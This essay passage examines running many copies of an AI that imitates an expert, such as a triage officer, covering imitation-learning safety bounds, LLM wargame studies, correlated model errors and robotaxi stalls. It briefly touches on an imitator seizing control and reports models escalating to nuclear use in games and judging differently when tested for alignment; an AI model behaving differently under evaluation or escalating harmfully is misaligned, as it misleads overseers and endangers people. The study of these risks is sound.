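Let *w* be the initial weight of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the copy always keeps that hypothesis among those it considers. As long as it does, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the expert in charge stays unlikely with the copy in charge. The event could be any disaster, so the result also bears on whether an imitator might seize control. The result assumes that an action has the same effect whether the expert or the copy chose it.

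The guarantee is far weaker than it sounds. With three colours, a hundred decisions, a starting weight of 1 in 100 for the true hypothesis, and α set at 1 in 10,000, the formula limits the probability of a disaster to less than 100% only if the expert's own chance of causing it starts with more than a million zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues call their limits' dependence on *w* a weakness.

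Their toy example went much better. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop looking like hers. The AI imitating her started with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a restaurant at only about three-eighths of the steps, so the AI asked her at about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

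#### What it costs

The amount of computation required is hard to estimate. Cohen and colleagues suggest using as hypotheses all programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input. This makes the copy computable, meaning that a computer could run it in principle. Running it in practice would be much harder, because programs are strings of bits and there are about 10³⁰ possible strings of just 100 bits. Cohen and Hutter (2020) say in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that they gave up tractability to get the safety result for an earlier design, which pursues reward and defers to a mentor.

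Engineers can approximate the idea by training a few imitators and consulting the expert when the imitators' outputs differ too much. Cohen and colleagues mention a robotics experiment that did this and found the imitator more robust. In another experiment, queries to the expert continued until the imitator's estimated error was well below the level that had triggered them. This required more queries in total but interrupted the expert less often.

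Every version needs an expert who answers in time, but the copy was built because she could not be everywhere. If a thousand sites each had 37 casualties, and the copy asked about 4% of them, one officer would get nearly 1,500 questions. Answering them at ten seconds each would take her about four hours, and some casualties have only minutes. A well-trained copy would ask less often about ordinary bombings and more often about anything new. An ambulance service would need a rota of officers on call and a rule for what the copy does when the phone network is down.

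### Language models in simulated crises

Wargames offer some evidence of how AI systems make decisions in situations that are new to everyone. The language models in these experiments learned much from people's writing, though they are not copies of particular experts. A few studies have compared the models' decisions with people's.

#### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is probably still the fullest comparison with real experts. In the study, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Each team advised the president twice, choosing from a total of 21 possible actions. Three OpenAI models each simulated a team of experts playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models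 matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath. This made no significant difference to the models' choices. For these models, at least, describing an expert was not enough to make them decide as she would. All three models are now very old, and the game did not test a real chain of decisions, because the first set of decisions did not affect the situation in the second.

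*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but compared them with business students instead of experts. Groups of students played countries or organisations in four crises, choosing from menus of three to six actions. Six models got the same briefings and menus. In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choice would give.

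The fall looks like compounding error, but part of it occurs because only the first figure includes a crisis about an American wildfire. That crisis had just one round, and it was the one in which the models agreed with the students most. The students' choices were also not necessarily good.

#### Longer games

In the longest games, models played only against each other. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the results carried over to later turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. League and Dawson give a figure of 95% for tactical use, but in Payne's paper that is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats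 or similar signals. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The most important result for the third premise is how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it unusually restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

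League and Dawson got a different result when they let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell whether the goals or the menus explain the difference from Payne's games.

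Other studies also suggest that models' behaviour in these games depends heavily on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical changes that greatly reduced escalation in an earlier wargame. Testing itself can change the result, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. A model may therefore behave differently in a real crisis than in a game.

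Experts can also judge a model by playing against it. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés spent five turns facing ChatGPT, which played Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside specialists on Russia found its moves coherent from one turn to the next, but too calm and methodical for the Kremlin. ChatGPT's instructions penalized escalation, which may explain some of the calm. The game shows that ChatGPT made a plausible opponent over a short chain of decisions, but no human expert played Russia for comparison, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT decided as well as a specialist would.

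*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe to use in a real crisis. The same would be true of drills for an AI trained to imitate a triage officer. An ambulance service could add a nerve agent, a second bomb or a radio failure, and make the AI deal with the results of its own decisions. It could put the officer, and a constable with a flowchart, through the same drill. The AI should not run a scene alone if it does worse than the constable, but doing better would show only that it can handle the surprises the organisers thought of.

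## The same mistake in many places

The fourth premise is that running a copy in many places at once brings its benefits without new harm. In the simplest case, the sites are far apart and each has its own medics and ambulances, so a decision at one site doesn't affect casualties at another. Even then, a thousand copies of one officer differ from a thousand officers, because the copies share all her weaknesses.

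### What scale offers

The largest benefit is that places with no expert can get an expert's decision. An ambulance service pays once to record the officer's decisions and train the system. Running the system at each additional site then costs little more than a phone, while each additional officer takes as long to train as the first.

Copies also treat equal cases equally, so two casualties with the same recorded wounds get the same coloured band in any town. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think algorithms are more likely to make decisions consistent than to make them unbiased. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome can be traced to a single algorithm. Consistency doesn't help casualties whom every copy mis-sorts, but it means an auditor has only one system to examine.

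Finally, one correction can repair every copy. Semmelweis could not persuade most leading physicians of his explanation, even when they had seen the death rates. If an ambulance service found a similar mistake in its copy, it could correct it at all thousand sites overnight.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its self-driving cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation that it is safe to go. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo had to pause its service.

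Waymo then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross more decisively. No city could retrain its human drivers that quickly, but human drivers would not all have stopped to consult the same office. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the worry that hundreds of frozen cars could block streets during an earthquake, flood or fire.

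### A thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 sites each have one decision to make. People get it wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will make 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the total will nearly always be between 30 and 70.

If 1,000 sites each use a copy of the same system to decide one case, and the system errs 2% of the time, they will make 20 errors on average. If the cases have nothing in common, the total will vary by only about 4, and the copy is simply better. But if every site faces the same kind of case, such as poisoning by the same gas, the copies will all give the same answer. The average is still 20 errors, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000.

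Most real situations fall between these extremes. Let *N* be the number of sites, *p* the error rate, and *r* the correlation between the errors at any two sites, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the total number of errors is

*N p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*)

With 1,000 sites, even a small correlation makes the copy's number of errors much more variable. If *r* is 0.1, the last bracket is about 101, and the standard deviation of that number rises from about 4 to about 44, more than twice the average.

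The correlation depends on the cases as well as on the system. The same thousand copies might have a correlation near zero on an ordinary weekend of car crashes and falls, and near one during a coordinated nerve agent attack. A correlation measured on ordinary weekends would therefore be a poor estimate of the correlation during an attack.

Correlation also says little about the very worst outcome. Consider two invented systems that both average 20 errors and have a correlation of about 0.1:

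- The first has a hard day one day in six, when each site independently has a 12% chance of error, and makes no errors on other days. It makes about 120 errors on a hard day and almost never more than 160.
- The second usually makes independent errors, but one day in ten all the sites face the same case and stand or fall together. One day in 500, all 1,000 sites are wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail at once. In a test of 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

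Assuming that people err independently makes them look better than they are. Officers learn from the same manuals, and some biases are widespread. Hedden and Raghavan give examples from hiring, where managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. If people's errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of their total would be 23 instead of 7. At 0.1 it would be 69, which is larger than the copy's. A fair comparison would set the correlation among people's errors against the correlation among the copy's, but neither seems to have been measured for triage.

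### Average or worst case

If each error kills one person and nobody can undo it, the choice should depend on the average number of errors. The copy's errors would kill an average of 20 people per round, compared with 50 for human errors. Over fifty rounds, that is about 1,000 deaths with the copy and 2,500 with people. If all the sites face the same case in each round, there is a 64% chance that the copy fails at every site in at least one of the fifty rounds. A minister might find that disaster harder to survive politically than 2,500 scattered deaths, but the people at risk have no reason to prefer the scattered deaths.

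When harm grows faster than the number of errors, the decision to delegate should depend on the worst case. Suppose reserve teams can reach and re-sort up to 200 wrongly sorted casualties in time to save them. People make about 50 errors a round, and the teams correct them all. The copy usually makes none, but 2% of the time it makes 1,000, and 800 of those casualties die. The copy therefore averages 20 errors and 16 deaths a round, against practically no deaths for people. More patients die with the copy, even though it makes fewer than half as many errors, because its errors come together and exceed what the reserve teams can correct.

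Timing matters for the same reason. If the 1,000 cases are spread over three years, a shared error may be easier to deal with than scattered ones. Somebody may notice by the tenth case that the copy always misjudges the same injury, and one correction then protects the other 990 casualties. This only works if the error is visible, and in triage it often isn't. If all 1,000 cases occur in the same hour, even a visible error is noticed too late.

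A service could reasonably accept a copy that performs well on average for everyday emergencies and still refuse to rely on it alone in a national attack.

### How a better algorithm can give worse results

The name for this problem, monoculture, comes from agriculture, where it means a region planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In decision-making, it means that one system, or several very similar ones, makes all the decisions in a domain. The analogy suggests that a monoculture does worse in rare disasters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can also do worse in normal times, when the analogy suggests it would do better, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anyone it replaces.

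Their model has two firms hiring from one pool of candidates. In an invented example, two hospitals each need a surgeon, and the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever hospital hires them. The hospitals choose in random order. For simplicity, the only possible mistake is to rank the best candidate last and the middling one first. Each hospital's own committee makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other. A shared algorithm makes it 5% of the time.

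If both hospitals use their committees, the best candidate goes unhired only when both committees misjudge her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, they both reject her whenever it misjudges her, which happens 5% of the time. Each hospital gets an average value of 7.30 with committees and 7.25 with the algorithm.

The hospitals can't easily avoid ending up slightly worse off than if both used committees, because each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If one goes back to its committee while the other keeps the algorithm, its average falls to about 7.08. If both are using committees, the first to adopt the algorithm raises its average to about 7.83.

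The loss is small here, as it is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one with three candidates, total value was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some versions of their model show no loss, and under certain conditions a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Such results assume that firms can choose which method to use. A hospital that sees its competitors missing good surgeons can profit by switching to a different method. An ambulance crew does not have that choice if its ministry has bought one triage system for the whole country.

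The effect also requires a second chooser who might catch what the first one missed. Casualties at separate sites usually aren't assessed twice, but where someone does sort them again, the hospital figures apply. If two medics each misjudge 20% of casualties independently, and whoever is right prevails, together they misjudge only 4%. A copy that misjudges 5% and then checks its own work still misjudges 5%. An ambulance service that uses a copy for the first round of triage would therefore benefit from having someone else do the second.

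### How alike different systems are

Using several AI systems instead of one can keep the same mistake from being repeated everywhere, depending on how different the systems are. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that separate systems are more likely to give the same people the same outcomes when they share data or models. Today's language models share much of their training data because their developers all draw on the public internet.

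*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

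Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had decided independently.

Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

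The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Spiro also defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they would make the same error on every question. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

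All of these models are now old, but newer ones are not obviously more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers to a question was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones:

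*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

The divisor is the same bracketed term that multiplied the variance across 1,000 sites. For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. They were much less correlated with small models that anyone can download, at 0.07 on average.

### Alike compared with what

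In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that models can be called too similar only relative to some expectation of how similar they should be. Two of them also worked on studies that found or predicted harm from similarity, so they are not hostile to the idea that it can be harmful.

Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions right and 55% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Each model is right 75% of the time overall, so someone who knew only this would expect both to be wrong on 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of questions. But even if their errors are independent within each type, both will be wrong on about 10%, because both struggle with the hard ones.

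When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions in Kim and colleagues' two sets, most of the excess similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models even looked slightly less alike than expected. But they had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to one another, but the similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

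Hossain and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the small downloadable models and then comparing the leading ones. On their main test, the average correlation between leading models hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second test, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. This suggests that question difficulty alone doesn't explain the correlation, although the questions that are hard for weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models.

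For delegation, the choice of baseline depends on what the ambulance service wants to know. To estimate how many casualties might be mis-sorted on the same day, it should not adjust for difficulty, because a mis-sorted casualty can die whether or not the case was hard to assess. It should adjust for difficulty when deciding whether to replace the system with people or a different system, since cases that everyone gets wrong are no reason to switch. The service would have to give the same cases to the copy and to the responders who would otherwise decide, then count how often decisions within each group fail on the same cases. None of these studies did this for medical decisions.

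### The case for a single system

Hedden and Raghavan examine three objections to monoculture and find it less harmful than its critics claim. One objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rates poorly may be rejected everywhere and never find work. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so just as many people would be unemployed if employers used different algorithms. Once the top candidate has taken the first job, the next employer using the same ranking hires the runner-up.

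This reply is convincing for hiring but not for separate emergencies. If the system wrongly tells a casualty in Leeds to wait, that does not free a place for a casualty in Bristol. If it underrates a certain injury, everyone with that injury waits, and none of them gets another chance with a second system. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on limited places. They give film awards as a case where a shared ranking probably would exclude more people, because every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine to future work.

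Another objection is that a single algorithm gives people too little power to improve their prospects, or too much temptation to game the system. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides. This objection hardly matters in triage, because an unconscious casualty can't change his behavior to suit the algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection, about information, more seriously. Several independent decision-makers together know more than one does, and they try more things. Suppose there are two treatments, and every clinic uses whichever has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky run early on, clinics that share one set of records may all abandon it and never discover their mistake. If the clinics form separate groups that each learn only from their own patients, at least one group will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated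 1,000 such choices in a row and found that separate groups were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. They also prove that this holds in general if the sequence of choices is long enough.

Their proof assumes that anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do. They point out that this fails in hiring, where a candidate can take only one job, but it holds for treatments at separate sites. The objection they find most compelling therefore applies more directly to an ambulance service than to the employers they mainly discuss. It also adds to the problem that a perfectly consistent copy leaves no variation in the records to learn from.

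Hedden and Raghavan's best defence of monoculture is that a single system can combine many separate judgements. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates chose slightly better people than firms did on their own, and both did better than a single algorithm no better informed than one firm. A triage system trained on many officers could similarly combine their judgements, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting so many is always practical. But pooling mainly lowers the error rate. The remaining errors still happen at every site together, so pooling improves the average outcome much more than the worst case.

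### Several systems instead of one

An ambulance service could divide its 1,000 sites among five systems, 200 to each. Suppose each system errs 2% of the time, independently of the others, and all the sites face the same kind of case. The average number of errors is still 20, but the chance that every site is wrong falls from 2% to about three in a billion. In about 9% of rounds, exactly one system fails, causing 200 errors, which the reserve teams can just barely handle. The average number of deaths falls from 16 to less than 1.

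Much of this gain depends on the five systems being independent. Suppose they instead overlap as much as the three leading judges did, with a correlation of 0.56. A simple way to model this is to treat the five as a single system 56% of the time. The average then rises to about 9 deaths, which is still better than 16 but far above 1.

Diversity also reduces accuracy if the other systems are worse than the best one. If they err 4% of the time instead of 2%, the average number of errors rises from 20 to 36. Whether diversity is still worthwhile depends on how many errors the reserve teams can correct.

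The service could instead have every site consult all five systems and follow the majority, but the evidence for this is fairly discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of test questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best one, and that the gains come from models that fail on different questions.

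Adding weaker models to a panel can make its judgments more independent and a little more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9 for the leading models alone. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% but slightly below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. On a second, harder test, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 67.3% for the six leading models.

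Asking one system the same question repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, so combining them cancelled the variation but left the error in the average. These errors were similar across models, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions.

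#### What the training data leaves out

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers with only one set of data can produce several systems that seldom fail together. The answer depends on where the errors come from. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the numbers the model starts with. If a different start would often have given the right answer, developers can train several systems on the same data and expect their errors to differ.

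If the data lack something, retraining on them won't help. If ten systems were trained on records without any cases of a rare injury, none of them would have learned about it. If the injury affects one casualty in a thousand, the service needs about 4,600 records to reduce the chance of such a gap to 1%, however many systems it trains. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold warn that for difficult cases like this, running several models gives "false security" without independent sources of data.

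Splitting the training data between two systems can help a little. Their paper cites an earlier result that two systems trained on separate halves can both fail on the same case less often than one system trained on all the data fails. The result assumes that some rule available to the systems fits every case perfectly, which is optimistic for medicine. Each system will also tend to be less accurate by itself, and splitting doesn't help with an injury that is missing from both halves.

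Buying from five vendors may not help much either if all five built their products on the same language model. Suppose systems built on half of the available base models never misjudge a certain kind of burn, while systems built on the other half misjudge it 20% of the time. On average, two systems will both be wrong 1% of the time if their base models were chosen separately, and 2% of the time if they share one. A service that wants diversity should therefore ask vendors which data and which base model they used, and should keep some officers making decisions at sites of their own. But people's errors may also be less independent of the systems' errors than they seem. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to go wrong on the same subjects as language models do, presumably because the models learned from human writing. He had only five subject areas to compare,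 so this is weak evidence.

### Introducing a system in stages

A service can also limit the damage by starting with ten sites, then a hundred, and expanding to a thousand only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear in ordinary use. If the copy has a fault that shows up once in 200 decisions, ten sites making a hundred decisions each will almost certainly reveal it, and it will have affected at most ten sites by then. But a fault that only a nerve agent would trigger could go undetected at every stage.

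Some faults appear only on a large scale. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they caused trouble only when a large fleet met a large power cut. A copy that phones an officer whenever it is unsure could overload the phone line in the same way if a thousand sites met the same strange case. To reveal this fault, the service would need a drill in which every site meets the same unfamiliar case on the same afternoon, because waiting longer between stages would not expose it.

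Updates need stages too, because a correction sent to every copy overnight can also spread a new fault to all of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. Staging an update gives up some of the speed that makes central correction attractive, since the old fault remains at the sites that have to wait. If a fault is killing people now, a service might accept the risk and update every site within hours. For a small improvement in accuracy, it can leave most sites on the old version for a few weeks, so that they aren't all running the new version if it turns out to be wrong.

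## Decisions that affect one another

When several sites share a hospital or a road, decisions that are right for each site can produce a bad result overall. Suppose ten bombs go off in a city, and each leaves 40 people who need surgery. The same trauma centre is nearest to all ten sites, and it has 40 free beds. At each site, an AI copy of the triage officer checks that the centre has room for its 40 casualties and sends them there. The centre receives 400 people, while nine other hospitals slightly further away, each with 40 free beds, receive none.

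The officer would have made the same choice at any of these sites, and it would have been right if hers had been the only bomb. Every copy has imitated her perfectly on a familiar kind of case, so the second and third premises hold, but people still die waiting for surgeons. Ten human officers who couldn't reach one another might also overload the centre, but probably less severely, because one might remember the centre turning her ambulances away last winter and another might prefer the hospital where he trained.

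### What one person's records leave out

In behaviour cloning, each penalty compares one recorded choice with one prediction. The number of survivors depends on what others are choosing at that moment, but the penalty doesn't. Suppose *V*(*a*, *n*) is the expected number of survivors from one site if its casualties go to hospital *a* and those from *n* other sites go there too. For the nearest hospital, *V*(*a*, 0) is high and *V*(*a*, 9) is very low. The officer's records contain only cases where *n* was zero or close to it, because she never worked alongside nine people who decided exactly as she did.

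More of her records would have the same gap, and so would a test on incidents that the engineers kept out of training. Training on outcomes doesn't fill the gap either if the outcomes come from the same incidents, because they would correctly show that her patients did well when she sent them to the nearest centre with free beds.

No one has run a thousand copies of an AI triage officer, so the evidence comes from robotaxis, trading systems and language models. Most of these were not trained purely by imitation, but that matters less here than for the other premises, because the overcrowding at the trauma centre comes from every system following the same rule, however it was trained.

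### Competition for the same beds

If the copies can't communicate, they would do better by each picking a hospital at random than by all picking the best one. With ten copies and ten hospitals, the chance that no copy picks a given hospital is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so on average about 6.5 hospitals receive patients. That fills about 260 beds instead of 40.

A copy that always makes the officer's most probable choice has no such variation. Its consistency is a handicap here, though consistency made Goldberg's models more accurate than his psychologists. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves the extreme case, in which two identical programs with the same input and no randomness get the worst possible result in a game that rewards them for differing.

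In one experiment, 16 language models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, any valid answer would do. In the other two, the instructions promised a reward for giving either the same answer as an unseen partner or a different one. When any answer would do, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time and two people agreed 14% of the time. When the reward was for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people and 9% for two different models.

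The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure thing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Raising the temperature helped, as did having the model list many answers and pick one at random. Models that reason step by step also did better, so the newest models may differ from their copies more easily than these 2025 models did.

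Choosing a hospital is like choosing a freight carrier, because both can run out of room. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 firms that each used a language model to pick a carrier from a list of up to 20, every day for 30 days. Each model ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with room. On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 firms ranked the same carrier first. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same favourite, and dividing the firms among the three vendors had no clear effect.

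About 90% of loads still found a carrier. A fixed scoring rule that ranked carriers identically for every firm placed only 23% of loads when all 20 carriers were on the list. The language models had an advantage because their instructions gave firms different priorities, such as cost or reliability. Their prompts otherwise shared a single format, and Ezaki and colleagues regard the first day's agreement as an upper bound on how much independently built systems would agree.

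In the simulation, showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the firms' average net benefit. Loads went out one at a time, and the capacity figure changed after each one. The copies in the trauma centre example could also see the number of free beds, but after the bombs all ten read "40" at the same moment. A bed count would help only if each decision reserved the beds immediately, so that the next copy no longer saw them as free.

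### Prices and queues

Decisions also change the information that later decisions depend on. Once the nearest centre reports a long queue, the copies may all switch to the next nearest at the same time and overload it.

In the freight simulation, feedback spread demand across carriers. In one run, the favourite carrier's price hit its ceiling within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. This correction raised the average price that firms paid from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes, demand still spread out, but later. They conclude that demand spread mainly because full carriers turned loads away. An overloaded hospital can also turn ambulances away, but a bleeding patient may not survive the trip to another hospital.

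In financial markets, a falling price may cause many similar trading systems to sell together, which pushes the price down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and amplify shocks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, raised the same concern in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces the risk to firms relying on common models, data or infrastructure.

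These are warnings, not reports of a crash that similar AI models caused. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) says that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Regulators might also miss early signs of trouble. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed financial authorities and found that only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms' trades more alike. Central banks have since started to study the question in simulated markets, as in the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which uses language models as portfolio managers.

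Experiments in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, suggest that copies of an AI system do not always act alike. AI investors decided whether to withdraw from a fund, and withdrawing became more attractive as more of the others did it. Simple programs that learned by trial and error settled on a common rule. If the fund's investment could default, they withdrew too often, even when staying would have paid better, because rare large losses had too much influence on what they learned.

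Language models with identical prompts had to decide whether to withdraw from a fund. They made different predictions about what the others would do, so when the outcome depended on those predictions, some withdrew and others stayed. Surprisingly, their decisions were more consistent when each model received slightly different private information about the fund. Anyone planning to use many copies of a model would therefore have to test them together, since it isn't safe to assume either that the copies will agree or that they will disagree.

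Breeden suggests that markets may need safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Hospitals could not pause triage for an hour the way markets can pause trading.

### Calls to the same supervisors

Human attention is another resource that can run out. In San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that the staff fell behind. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of *Fast Company*'s research in city records, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, so the stalled cars took up the attention of city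 staff as well as Waymo's.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars share five remote staff, who take two minutes over each question and so can answer 150 an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a question once every ten hours, which makes 100 an hour, and the staff cope easily. In a power cut, each moving car sends one every half hour. That makes 2,000 an hour at first, and cars stop to wait for answers faster than the staff can release them. After an hour, about 800 are standing still. The number moving keeps falling until it reaches 75, with 925 waiting, because 75 cars send only the 150 questions an hour that the staff can answer.

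Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked less like a software failure in the cars than an "operational management failure". Such cars normally stop to ask for help when unsure, which is sensible for one car on a quiet street. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, an American insurance institute found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, but a crash rate per car doesn't measure what happens when hundreds of cars stop together.

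Stalled robotaxis can also delay their own recovery. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, several robotaxis stalled in traffic and some reportedly ran out of battery. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same congestion. The city now keeps robotaxis out of certain areas during big events.

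After the update Waymo made following the power cut, its cars could still stall for other reasons. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections during heavy rain in November 2026, and the company again paused its service in the city.

### An opponent who finds one weakness

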